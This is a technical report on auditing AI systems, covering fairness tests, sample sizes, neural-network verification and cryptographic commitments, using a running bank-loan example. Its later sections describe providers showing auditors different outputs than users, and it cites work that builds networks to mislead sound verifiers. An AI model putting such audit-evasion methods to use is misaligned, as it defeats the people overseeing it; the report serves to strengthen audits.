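# Mathematical methods for auditing AI systems, and the limits of formal guarantees for deployed models

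## What an AI audit is and what a mathematical guarantee says

In an AI audit, someone independent of the system's developers checks the system against stated requirements and reports the result. The purpose is accountability, meaning that a person or organisation must answer for how the system behaves and bear consequences if it behaves badly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists laws in the European Union, Canada and New York City that already require audits or assessments of certain systems. Researchers have proposed mathematical methods, including statistical tests, proofs about neural networks and cryptographic protocols, that would let outsiders check an audit's conclusion instead of trusting the auditor.

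The proofs come from software verification, in which computer scientists prove mathematically that a program such as a compiler or an operating-system kernel does what its designers intended. The statistical tests come from studies of discrimination like the one by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés and found that White-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than African-American-sounding names on identical résumés. In the 2010s researchers and journalists applied similar tests to algorithms. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites, as an example, the news organisation ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. The audit reported bias against defendants of color.

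### Who audits whom, and for what

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit by four conditions: the assessor works separately from the team that engineered the system, the assessment has a named target, the target is held to stated expectations, and the assessment is meant to inform a judgement that has consequences. Under this definition, a paper that measures bias in a toy model trained by the same researchers is not an audit, however good the measurements are. An assessment by a separate team inside the same company can qualify.

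The last part is the easiest to lose. An audit does not end with an analysis of performance, according to *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence; the audited organisation also has to be responsible for acting on the outcome. Where an audit is badly designed, the claim that a system has passed one can lend credibility to a system that does not work, which critics call "audit washing". Practice is still some way from the definition. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed the literature on audits of integrated AI systems and found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities, most of them without an external, independent auditor. As of September 2026 there was no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of the most advanced models, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier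 AI development?*

The provider is the company or body that runs the system, though it may not have built it. *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, Godinot's doctoral thesis on audits of deceptive providers, notes that the provider may be one link in a longer supply chain. The terms for auditors are less settled. If a bank hires an outside firm to test its loan model, Cen and Alur would call the firm an external auditor because it does not belong to the bank. Birhane and colleagues would call the same firm internal because it has a contract with the bank, and they keep "external" for journalists, academics and campaigners who have no such contract. In this report, "auditor" used alone means a person or body independent of the provider. People also disagree about whether an auditor can be independent of a client who pays it.

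### Three kinds of claim about a loan model

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. The model receives an application x, with details such as income, debts and years in the current job, and returns f(x), which is 1 for "approve" or 0 for "refuse". Applicants fall into two groups, A and B, and an auditor has to find out whether the model treats them unequally. "Unequally" can mean several things, and the chosen meaning determines which kind of mathematics is useful.

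An average claim concerns a rate over the input distribution, that is, over the probabilities with which different applications reach the bank. For example, the approval rates of the two groups differ by at most five percentage points:

|P(f(x) = 1, given group A) − P(f(x) = 1, given group B)| ≤ 0.05

The quantity on the left is the demographic parity gap. If the model approves 62% of group A and 55% of group B, the gap is seven points and the claim is false. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur write this and many other requirements as g(f) ≤ 0, where g is a function of the whole model f. Here g(f) is the gap minus 0.05.

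An auditor can test a claim about an average by sampling. The auditor collects applications, runs them through the model, computes the approval rate for each group and attaches a margin of error that depends on the number of applications. These rates don't establish how the model treats any individual applicant. Suppose the model approves every group B applicant who lives in the city and refuses every one who lives in the countryside, while it judges group A on income. If 55% of group B live in the city and 55% of group A earn enough, the two groups have the same approval rate. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a system can satisfy simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning.

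A worst-case claim concerns every input in a set. For the bank, it might be that no application in a set S would get a different decision if only the applicant's group changed: f(x, A) = f(x, B) for every x in S. Cen and Alur also give a softer version, individual fairness, which requires that similar applicants get similar treatment. Formally, D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every pair of applicants, where d measures how different the applicants are, D measures how different their outcomes are, and L is a constant that limits how fast outcomes may change as applicants change.

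One exception disproves a claim of this kind, but passing tests can't prove it unless they cover the whole set. If one application in a million triggers the fault, 10,000 random queries have about a 1% chance of hitting it. Formal verification instead uses the model's arithmetic to reason about the whole set at once. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a small example in which the "model" returns its input unchanged. The claim is that the output is at least 1 whenever the input is within 0.1 of 1. The input 0.99 is a counterexample because it meets the condition but produces an output of 0.99. A verifier for a neural network searches for counterexamples through many layers of arithmetic.

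A worst-case claim is stronger than an average one only in some respects, and neither implies the other. A worst-case claim must hold for every input, however rare, so the counterexample may be an application that nobody will ever send. If the bank never gives the model the applicant's group, the claim f(x, A) = f(x, B) is trivially true, because changing the group cannot change the output. Approval rates may still differ widely between groups, because the model can use postcodes or job histories that correlate with group membership.

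A process claim is a claim that the provider used a stated model or procedure. An applicant whom the bank refused in March might want to know whether the bank used the same model that the auditor tested in January. A regulator might want to know whether the bank trained the model without the column that records group membership. The auditor can't settle either question for certain by observing the model's answers, because two different models can give the same answers to every question the auditor asked.

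The bank can do this with cryptography. In January it publishes a commitment, a cryptographic seal that fixes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without revealing them. In March it supplies a zero-knowledge proof. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything beyond its truth. Here the proof would show that the sealed weights, applied to this woman's application, give "refuse", which can be true even if the model is unfair.

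The pairing of claims with methods is a rule of thumb, because verifiers can also prove statements about rates, the subject of *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024). These proofs require a mathematical description of the input distribution, which is hard to write for loan applicants.

### Specifications, soundness and completeness

Formal methods are the part of computer science that uses mathematical proof to specify, design and check systems. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a verifier as taking a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and outputting yes or no. Some verifiers also produce a certificate for a "yes". The property, stated precisely, is called the specification. For traditional software, *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the example that a program never deadlocks, meaning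 its parts never get stuck waiting for one another. For the bank, the system is the network with its weights, the environment is the range of possible applications (for example, ages from 18 to 100 and no negative incomes), and the specification is that the decision stays the same when only the group changes.

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it accepts every true one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects every claim is sound and one that accepts every claim is complete. In the loan case, soundness protects applicants from the verifier accepting a false claim, and completeness protects the bank from it rejecting a true one.

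Verifiers often give up some completeness for speed. Suppose the model approves any application that scores at least 0.5, and the claim is that it approves everyone who earns more than 80,000 and has no debts. The lowest score such an applicant can get is 0.53, but finding it exactly would take too long, so the verifier computes a cautious lower bound of 0.48 and cannot certify the claim, even though it is true. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) therefore allows three answers, "holds", "violated" and "unknown", and counts a verifier as complete only if it never returns "unknown" and is right whenever it returns "violated". An "unknown" is not evidence against the bank, though a hurried reader of an audit report could easily mistake it for that.

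A sound verifier does not pass a model that violates the property being checked, but papers describe this guarantee in seemingly opposite terms. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining neural networks, glosses soundness as "no false positives", where a positive is a certificate that the property holds. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, says that a sound verifier prevents false negatives, where a positive is an alarm that something is wrong.

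Both notions have a version that tolerates a small probability of error. *Sciduction* (2012) calls a verifier probabilistically sound if it is sound with high probability, so the same terms can describe statistical tests. A test that has at most a 5% chance of passing a bank with an excessive gap is sound in this weaker sense, and so is a cryptographic proof that a cheating bank could forge only with negligible probability.

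### What the auditor can see

With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs and see the model's outputs. For the loan model, that means making up applications and reading the decisions. Each input together with its output is called a query. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity. Casper and colleagues also include the ability to train the model further in white-box access. They call access to background material, such as training data, source code and internal test results, "outside-the-box" access.

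Grey-box access lies between white-box and black-box access, but researchers define it differently. For Casper and colleagues, it is limited information about the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities behind its outputs. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigations after an incident, it means almost the reverse. The investigator has logs, prompts and records of tool use, but nothing from inside the model. Readers of an audit report therefore learn little from the term "grey-box access" alone. Godinot avoids the term and lists each item the auditor gets, which seems the better practice.

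The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. Queries are enough to estimate the gap in approval rates. Formal verification of a network normally needs the weights, because the verifier analyzes them directly. For a process claim, the auditor may need to see very little, but the provider must produce the commitment and the proof. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that outside researchers often have only black-box access, while a company's own teams may see everything. How much this difference affects what auditors find is an empirical question, on which there is separate evidence.

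### If these assumptions hold

Every mathematical guarantee about an AI system has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this property holds". For a sampling audit of the bank, the guarantee might be that if the auditor drew the applications at random from those the bank receives, and the model that answered the auditor is the one that decides on loans, then the reported range contains the true gap in at least 95% of such audits. For a verification, it might be that if the bank's computers calculate the function that the verifier analysed, then no application in the set gets a different decision when only the group changes.

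The "if" is unavoidable because an auditor sees only a limited number of answers. Cen and Alur point out that concluding something about all the others requires some assumption about how the model produces its answers. If that assumption fails, the conclusion is unsupported, but this doesn't show that the bank discriminates. The failure may be hard to notice because the text of the report doesn't change. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key one stops holding.

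Each method has assumptions peculiar to it, but four come up again and again. They are worth putting as questions to any guarantee.

1. Is it the right specification? Equal approval rates are one reading of fairness. Godinot lists others, among them equalized odds, which for loans would compare approval rates among the applicants who go on to repay, and separately among those who do not. A bank can pass on the first measure and fail on the second, and a flawless proof about the wrong formula does nothing for the people it refuses.

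2. Are the inputs representative? An average claim is only as good as the match between the applications in the test and those that arrive in use, and Godinot asks how an outside auditor could be sure of that match. For a worst-case claim the worry is whether the set S contains the applications that people actually send.

3. Is it the same model? The bank might answer the auditor with one model and its customers with another, or replace the model a week after the audit. It might also keep the model and change what surrounds it, which Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift: a new filter or a different routing rule can alter the behaviour of a system whose weights are untouched.

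4. Is the execution faithful? A proof is about a mathematical function, and computers round their numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits the discrepancy to build networks that mislead sound verifiers. Less dramatically, a provider may save money by serving a compressed copy of the model or by using cheaper hardware.

Methods differ in which of these questions they leave open. Testing the bank's live system largely avoids the fourth, since the answers come from the real machines, but depends heavily on the answer to the second. A commitment with a zero-knowledge proof is meant to answer the third. Mathematics can't answer the first, because somebody has to decide what equal treatment means before it can be tested or proved.

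## Turning a rule into a statistical test

### From a legal text to a formula

US federal guidelines on hiring contain a definition of unequal outcomes that an auditor can compute directly. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure works to one group's disadvantage. As a formula, an employer stays within the rule if

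lowest selection rate / highest selection rate ≥ 0.8

The bank in the running example approves 62% of group A and 55% of group B. The ratio is 0.89, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the seven-point gap breaks the five-point limit. The opposite can happen when rates are low. An employer who hires 4% of one group and 2% of another meets the five-point limit with a gap of two points, but breaks the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.5. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, describe a small demographic parity gap as a stronger version of the four-fifths rule. For a five-point limit, that is true only if the higher rate is at least 25%. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, treat the choice between difference and ratio as a normative question that can't be settled mathematically.

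Most legal texts contain no formula. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) points out that an auditor has to interpret unclear legal terms to turn them into a test, and predicts that audits will work best on simple violations that the law defines explicitly. Even for these violations, a court may admit a statistical result as evidence but give it little weight.

The legal consequences of a gap can also change while the formula stays the same. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others and can be unlawful without proof of intent. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (June 2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. It said unequal outcomes should create liability only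 when they strongly suggest intent. The agency responsible for the guidelines planned to rescind parts of them and projected final action for November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

Lending rules moved the same way. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation, according to a notice on its *12 CFR Part 1002* page, and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the change took effect on July 21. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that it does not alter the Fair Housing Act or state laws. Two organisations sued in October to reverse the change, and Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026)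 describes the case from the plaintiffs' side. For now, a seven-point gap could support a disparate-impact claim over mortgages, but the federal credit rule no longer provides for such a claim over car loans. The calculation is still useful in both cases because comparing outcomes across groups is, as the National Law Review puts it, a statistical method and not a legal theory. The results can also serve as evidence of intent.

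### Presumptions and errors

Once there is a formula, Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test. Such a test starts from a default assumption, called the null hypothesis, and abandons it only if the data would be unlikely were it true. With the legal requirement written as g(f) ≤ 0, the auditor can start from either side:

- Presumption of compliance: the null hypothesis is g(f) ≤ 0, and someone has to show a violation.
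- Presumption of non-compliance: the null hypothesis is g(f) > 0, and someone has to show that the system complies.

The null hypothesis works like a legal presumption, so it determines who bears the burden of proof. If the law presumes compliance and doesn't require disclosure, the provider has no incentive to hand over data, because weak evidence won't overturn the presumption. If the law instead presumes noncompliance, the employer in Cen and Alur's example would want to give the auditor enough evidence to show that its hiring process is unbiased.

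An auditor can wrongly accuse a bank that complies or wrongly clear one that doesn't. The standard procedure caps the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, often at 5%, and then looks for the test that most often rejects it when it is false. The choice of null hypothesis therefore determines which error the cap limits. If the null hypothesis is that the bank complies, the cap limits false accusations, which is completeness in the probabilistic sense. The cap provides soundness, the protection against clearing a violator, only if the null hypothesis is that the bank doesn't comply.

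Suppose the auditor samples 500 applications from each group and finds approval rates of 62% and 55%. By the normal approximation, the estimated seven-point gap has a standard error of about 3.1 points. If the auditor presumes that the bank complies with the five-point limit, only an observed gap above 10.1 points would reject that presumption, so the bank passes. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the observed gap would have to be slightly below zero to reject it, which is impossible, so the bank fails. At approval rates like these, 500 applications per group are too few to clear any bank presumed non-compliant, even one with identical rates in the sample.

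With 5,000 applications per group, the two cut-offs move to 6.6 and 3.4 points, and an observed gap of seven points establishes a violation. A bank whose true gap is seven points would still go undetected about 35% of the time, compared with 84% at the smaller sample size. An audit finding of "no significant violation" means little unless the report also states how large a violation the test would probably have detected.

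### Parity, opportunity and calibration

Demographic parity compares approval rates regardless of whether applicants would repay. Other fairness criteria take that outcome into account. Let Y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not, let Ŷ be the model's decision, and let S be the model's estimate of the applicant's probability of repaying.

- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | group A, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B, Y = 1). Applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups.
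- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = t) = t for every score t. Of the applicants with a score of 0.8, 80% repay. A fairness audit checks this within each group.

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for applicants who would default. A bank usually can't satisfy all of these criteria together. In the following example, the score takes only two values, and the bank approves everyone who scores 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
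|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Score 0.8, approved | 800, of whom 640 would repay | 400, of whom 320 would repay |
| Score 0.2, refused | 200, of whom 40 would repay | 600, of whom 120 would repay |
| Would repay (base rate) | 68% | 44% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 94% | 73% |
| Approved, among those who would default | 50% | 14% |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and the bank applies the same cut-off to everyone. Yet it refuses 27% of creditworthy applicants in group B and 6% of those in group A.

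The conflict comes from the difference in base rates. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, a the approval rate among those who would repay and b the approval rate among those who would default. Among the group's approved applicants,

repayers / defaulters = [p / (1 − p)] × [a / b]

Calibration at 0.8 means that four out of five approved applicants repay, so the left side is 4 in both groups. The factor p / (1 − p) is 2.13 for group A and 0.79 for group B, so a / b must also differ, and the groups cannot have the same values of both a and b. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the model never approves a defaulter.

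If the bank only had to achieve equal opportunity, it could do so by treating applicants with equal scores differently depending on their group. If it also approved 470 of the 600 low-scoring applicants in group B, chosen at random, it would approve 94% of the creditworthy applicants in each group, but also 81% of group B's defaulters, compared with 50% of group A's. An auditor can measure these rates, but someone else has to decide which ones the bank must equalize.

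The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its records lack the bottom half of the table. An auditor can check calibration at 0.8 from past loans, but needs more data or assumptions to check equal opportunity.

### Reducing criteria to yes-or-no questions

Couteau and colleagues reduce all of these criteria to one kind of quantity, the probability that a fixed yes-or-no rule gives a "yes" for an audit record. Each record contains an input, the model's output and any further facts the criterion needs, such as the applicant's group or a human judge's verdict. The probability is an average over the input distribution, so the auditor can estimate it by applying the rule to a sample of records.

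| Criterion | Averages needed | Yes-or-no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | Was the prediction wrong? |
| Harmful outputs | 1 | Did the judge label the output harmful? |
| Demographic parity | 4 | In the group? In the group and approved? (for each group) |
| Equal opportunity | 4 | In the group and repaid? In the group, repaid and approved? (for each group) |
| Equalized odds | 8 | The same, repeated for defaulters |
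| Calibration at score t | 2 | Score t? Score t and repaid? |
| Average-case robustness | 1 | Did a permitted small change to the input alter the output? |

A rate within a group is a ratio of two averages. If group B makes up 20% of applicants and the bank approves 55% of them, then 11% of all records are "in group B and approved", and 0.11 / 0.20 = 0.55. To compare two groups without dividing, the auditor can cross-multiply. With 80% of applicants in group A, of whom the bank approves 62%, the parity test becomes

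|0.496 × 0.20 − 0.11 × 0.80| ≤ 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.20

The left side is 0.0112 and the right side is 0.008, so the bank fails, which is the correct result for a gap of seven points. Calibration works similarly. In group A of the earlier table, 80% of applicants have a score of 0.8, and 64% both have that score and repay, which is exactly 0.8 × 80%.

Ratings on a scale can also be converted to yes-or-no results. If a judge rates an answer 3 out of 5, the auditor draws a random whole number from 1 to 5 and records "yes" if it is no greater than the rating. The probability of "yes" is 3/5, so over many answers the expected share of "yes" results is the average rating divided by 5.

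The reduction lets auditors use one sampling theory for many audits, but it doesn't make the yes-or-no answers reliable. If two honest judges disagree on up to 3% of a chatbot's outputs, their estimates of the harmful-output rate can differ by three points, a large gap if the provider claims a rate of 1%. Couteau and colleagues therefore require the parties to fix the judging procedure before they select the test records. They also built a protocol, a form of provider-supplied proof, in which the provider does most of the evaluations and the auditor checks a few.

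Worst-case claims do not fit this scheme, and neither do properties that nobody can write down as a rule.

### How many records an auditor needs

Hoeffding's inequality turns a desired margin of error into a sample size. Suppose an auditor collects n independent yes-or-no answers, each with the same unknown probability p of being "yes", and finds that a share p̂ of them are "yes". The inequality limits the probability that p̂ misses p by ε or more:

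P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To keep this probability at or below δ, set the right side to δ and solve for n:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, which gives ln(40) / 0.005, or 738 queries. The main attraction of random sampling is that this formula doesn't depend on the model, so it holds equally for a two-line rule and a neural network with a trillion weights.

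Estimating a gap between two groups requires more records. One simple method is to estimate each group's rate to within 0.025, so that the two errors add up to at most 0.05, and to allow each estimate a 2.5% chance of failure. Then n = ln(80) / 0.00125, or 3,506 records per group. If group B makes up 1% of the population and the auditor draws records at random, finding 3,506 members of group B takes about 350,000 records. Equal opportunity counts only people who would repay. If 44% of group B would repay, the number rises to about 800,000.

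Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the two rates requires fewer samples, because the errors in the two rates rarely both reach their maximum in opposite directions. With n samples from each group, the condition becomes n ≥ ln(2/δ) / ε². If group B makes up only 1% of a random sample, group A's rate is almost exact, and nearly all the uncertainty in the difference comes from group B's rate.

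| What the auditor wants to know, at 95% confidence | Records needed |
|---|---|
| One rate, within 5 points | 738 |
| A gap within 5 points, bounding each rate separately | 3,506 per group |
| A gap within 5 points, bounding the difference | 1,476 per group |
| The same gap, one group is 1% of a random sample, each rate separately | about 350,000 in total |
| The same gap and sample, bounding the difference | about 75,000 in total |

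An auditor who can draw records directly from the small group avoids most of this work. The bank may have a list of the group's members, but an outside auditor often doesn't.

A margin of five points is also too wide for judging a five-point limit. Telling a gap of seven points from a gap of five requires a margin of about one point. Because the required sample size is proportional to 1/ε², it grows by a factor of 25, to about 37,000 records per group. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it covers every possible p. The normal approximation would give smaller numbers, but they would still grow in proportion to 1/ε². Couteau and colleagues prove that, for rates not close to 0 or 1, the number of fresh samples from a real population must grow at this rate even if the provider helps with the evaluation.

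Yan and Zhang asked whether an auditor could do better by choosing queries instead of drawing them at random. If the auditor knows that the model belongs to a certain family, they can pick queries whose answers rule out many members of that family. For linear models with d features and well-behaved data, learning the whole model takes on the order of d · ln(1/ε) queries. This is far fewer than the order of 1/ε² needed with random sampling when d is small and the required precision is high. Unlike random sampling, this approach depends on the assumption that the model belongs to the known family.

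### Failures too rare to appear in the test

An auditor testing for rare failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous instructions, may see none. Hoeffding's inequality works poorly in this case because, even after 3,000 trials with no failures, its one-sided upper bound on the failure rate is still about 2.2%.

A direct calculation gives a much better bound. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is at least 5% until p exceeds about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%.

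A failure rate of 0.1% may still be too high. On a service that answers a million prompts a day, it would mean up to 1,000 failures daily. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor needs three million clean trials. A single failure in the original 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%. These bounds hold only if the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor misses half of them, the bound doubles.

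### Checking many subgroups

A model can pass a parity test on every attribute separately and still treat some people very badly. Suppose a bank's applicants fall into two groups of equal size, A and B, and half of each group are women. If the bank approves only the women in group A and the men in group B, the approval rate is 50% for both groups and both sexes, even though the bank refuses every woman in group B and every man in group A.

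Auditors can also test combinations of attributes, but their number grows quickly. For each yes-or-no attribute, a subgroup can include only the "yes" cases, only the "no" cases, or both, so 20 attributes produce 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, overlapping subgroups.

Estimating many averages at once takes surprisingly little extra data. The auditor divides the allowed error probability δ among the k averages, so the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of k. Estimating one average to within 0.05 takes 738 records, and estimating 3.5 billion takes 5,133. These are averages over all records, such as the share that belong to a subgroup and received approval. Approval rates within tiny subgroups stay uncertain, for the same reason as with the 1% group.

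Without such a correction, an auditor who runs 100 independent tests at the 5% level on a bank that complies with every rule tested has a more than 99% chance of making at least one false accusation. Cen and Alur add that reusing the same data across audits invalidates the basic guarantees, so an auditor who notices a subgroup in one sample needs to confirm the finding in another. Repeating an audit over months raises similar problems.

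The harder obstacle is computation. Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, weight each subgroup's disparity by its size, so that tiny subgroups count for little. If g(x) is 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else, the weighted disparity is

P(g = 1) × |P(f = 1 | g = 1) − P(f = 1)|

This is the size of the covariance between belonging to the subgroup and getting approval, so the worst-treated subgroup is the one whose membership rule best predicts the bank's decisions. Finding it is the machine-learning problem of choosing the best-fitting rule from a family when no rule fits perfectly. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing subgroups is computationally equivalent to a weak form of this problem, which is hard in the worst case even for simple families of rules.

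An auditor can still search for badly treated subgroups with ordinary learning algorithms, which often work well on real data despite worst-case hardness. If the search finds one, fresh data are needed to confirm it. An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence that no such subgroup exists, because the algorithm may have missed it.

### Bias probes

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) addresses a smaller problem, in which the target is the largest gap between any two of k non-overlapping groups. The auditor submits one applicant from each group at a time and learns only how the decisions compare. For two groups, the answer is +1 if the model approves only the first applicant, −1 if only the second, and 0 if it treats them alike. The average answer over random pairs equals the demographic parity gap, regardless of how the auditor forms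 the pairs.

A bias probe is a function that predicts these comparisons. The auditor starts with every probe the assumed model family allows, queries only the combinations of applicants on which the remaining probes disagree, and discards the probes that the answers contradict. The auditor then uses the final probe to estimate the gap and to find where it is large, for example at which incomes.

The number of queries depends on two measures of the family's complexity. The star number s is the largest number of combinations for which some alternative probe differs from a baseline on each one alone, so that the auditor might have to check them one by one. The dimension D measures how many combinations the family can label in richly varied ways. Let ε be the share of combinations on which the learned probe may be wrong. For a small fixed probability of failure, Ajarra and Basu prove that any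 auditor needs at least on the order of

max{D, min{s, 1/ε}}

queries. Their algorithm, ALeBi, needs at most about min{s, D/ε}, ignoring logarithms. When D is small, D/ε is well below the 1/ε² of random sampling.

These bounds apply to learning the probe, but an auditor who only wants to estimate the gap doesn't need to learn the whole probe. As the paper acknowledges, two probes can disagree on many combinations and still imply the same gap, so the lower bound doesn't show that estimating the gap is as hard as learning the probe. The paper's claim that probes are learnable only if s is finite is doubtful, because it relies on s never exceeding D. In a family where each alternative differs from the baseline on one combination, s can be huge while D is 1.

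Ajarra and Basu trained linear models, random forests and small neural networks on the COMPAS reoffending data, a German credit dataset and a student dataset, and repeated each audit with ten random seeds. After 1,000 queries, ALeBi generally had a much smaller error than either direct sampling or an auditor that tried to reconstruct the model. Reconstruction could reach almost zero error when it identified the right model from a finite list of candidates. On COMPAS, ALeBi's error was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for Yan and Zhang's method, but both are far too small to matter for a five-point limit. The results are encouraging for cases where the auditor knows the model's family, but they provide little evidence about a large proprietary model whose structure the auditor can only guess.

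Ajarra and Basu also present the comparisons as a way to keep individual decisions confidential. For yes-or-no decisions, the protection is partial because an answer of +1 or −1 reveals both applicants' outcomes.

### Dependent prompts and unknown users

All the sample sizes so far assume that the records are independent and come from the population that the claim is about. This is a reasonable but difficult goal for loan applications, while both conditions are likely to fail for a general chatbot.

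Auditors often write test prompts that are variations of one another. Suppose an auditor writes 100 prompt templates and fills in each one 30 different ways, for 3,000 prompts in total. If the chatbot treats all versions of a template alike, the auditor has effectively run only 100 trials. With no failures, the rule of three then gives a bound of 3% instead of 0.1%. When results within a template are only partly correlated, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions per template and r is the correlation between their results. With r = 0.5, the 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 194 independent ones. Sending the same prompt repeatedly has a similar limitation, because it measures only how much the answers to that prompt vary.

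Even with 3,000 independent prompts, a test result applies only to the population the prompts were drawn from. Suppose 2% of real users ask about a topic on which the chatbot fails 10% of the time, and the test set doesn't include that topic. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.2%, yet the auditor may see no failures and report an upper bound of 0.1%. Drawing more prompts from the same source would tighten the bound but not correct it, because the topic would still be missing.

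If the auditor can limit the mismatch, they can calculate a limit on the resulting error. Let τ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the test population and the real population assign to any event. Couteau and colleagues show that an overall rate can then be off by at most τ. For a rate within a group that makes up a share β of the test population, the error can be as large as 2τ / (β − τ). With τ = 0.01 and a group that makes up 5% of the test population, the limit is one percentage point for the overall rate and 50 points for the group. They derive this for synthetic test data, which may represent small groups especially poorly. Their protocols don't establish τ, so someone has to justify it separately, which may take a large sample.

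People outside the company may not know what users ask a general chatbot, and there may be no single population to describe. Cen and Alur list the choice of queries as an open difficulty when the reference population is hard to define. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends auditing language models one use case at a time, starting with the highest-stakes ones. For example, an auditor could draw a random sample from last month's conversations with a bank's customer-service chatbot and estimate how often it gave wrong information about fees. The resulting guarantee would cover that bank's customers in that month, but not the same model answering medical questions.

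## Audits when the provider may deceive the auditor

A bank that wants to deceive the auditor can replace its model after the audit, or give the auditor different answers from the ones its customers receive. If it only replaces the model, the auditor still has genuine answers, which limit which models the bank can switch to. If the answers are false, the auditor needs information from another source.

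Godinot calls an audit manipulated if the auditor and the users would get different outputs for at least one input. The thesis lists real discrepancies between what auditors and users saw, without claiming that anyone intended them. TikTok's interface for researchers understated engagement figures and lacked some videos that were visible on its website. In 2025, the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots by user preference, differed from the version it released. Making a model fairer often reduces its accuracy somewhat, so a bank could gain by showing the auditor a fair model and using a more profitable one.

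### Which models the bank could switch to

Yan and Zhang study a bank that answers the auditor's queries truthfully but changes its model later. They assume that the bank must keep giving the same answers to those queries, because the auditor could send them again. The bank may change its decision on any other application.

Suppose the bank says it approves everyone whose income reaches a cut-off, but keeps the cut-off secret. The hypothesis class is the set of all models the bank might be using, which here means all possible cut-offs. If the bank refuses an applicant who earns 40,000 and approves one who earns 42,000, the auditor learns that the cut-off is above 40,000 and at most 42,000. The models that agree with every answer so far form the version space, and the bank can switch to any of them without contradicting itself.

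For a model h, let μ(h) be group A's approval rate minus group B's. The diameter of a version space V is the largest change in the gap that could go unseen:

diam(V) = max μ(h) − min μ(h), over all models h in V

If 2% of each group earn between 40,000 and 42,000, moving the cut-off within that range changes the gap by at most two percentage points. The auditor reports the midpoint of the possible gaps, which is within one point of the gap of every model the bank could switch to. Yan and Zhang call an estimate manipulation-proof to within ε if it is within ε of the gap of every model in the version space. To calculate the diameter (the difference between the largest and smallest possible gaps), the auditor has to know how incomes are distributed in each group, but not how the bank decides.

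An adaptive auditor chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. Each query can halve the share of applicants whose decision is still unknown, so seven queries are enough to get within one percentage point. An auditor who ignored the hypothesis class and relied on Hoeffding's inequality would need about 37,000 records per group for the same precision.

For other classes, Yan and Zhang describe the best adaptive strategy as a game against the least helpful answers possible. Let V[x, y] be the models in V that give answer y to query x. The number of queries still needed is

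Cost(V) = 0 if diam(V) ≤ 2ε, and otherwise 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V[x, y])

The auditor picks the query whose worse answer leaves the lowest Cost, the number of further queries needed in the worst case. No deterministic strategy has a better worst case. Yan and Zhang also prove that even approximating Cost well is computationally intractable, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. They therefore offer a randomised algorithm that runs faster but may need more queries.

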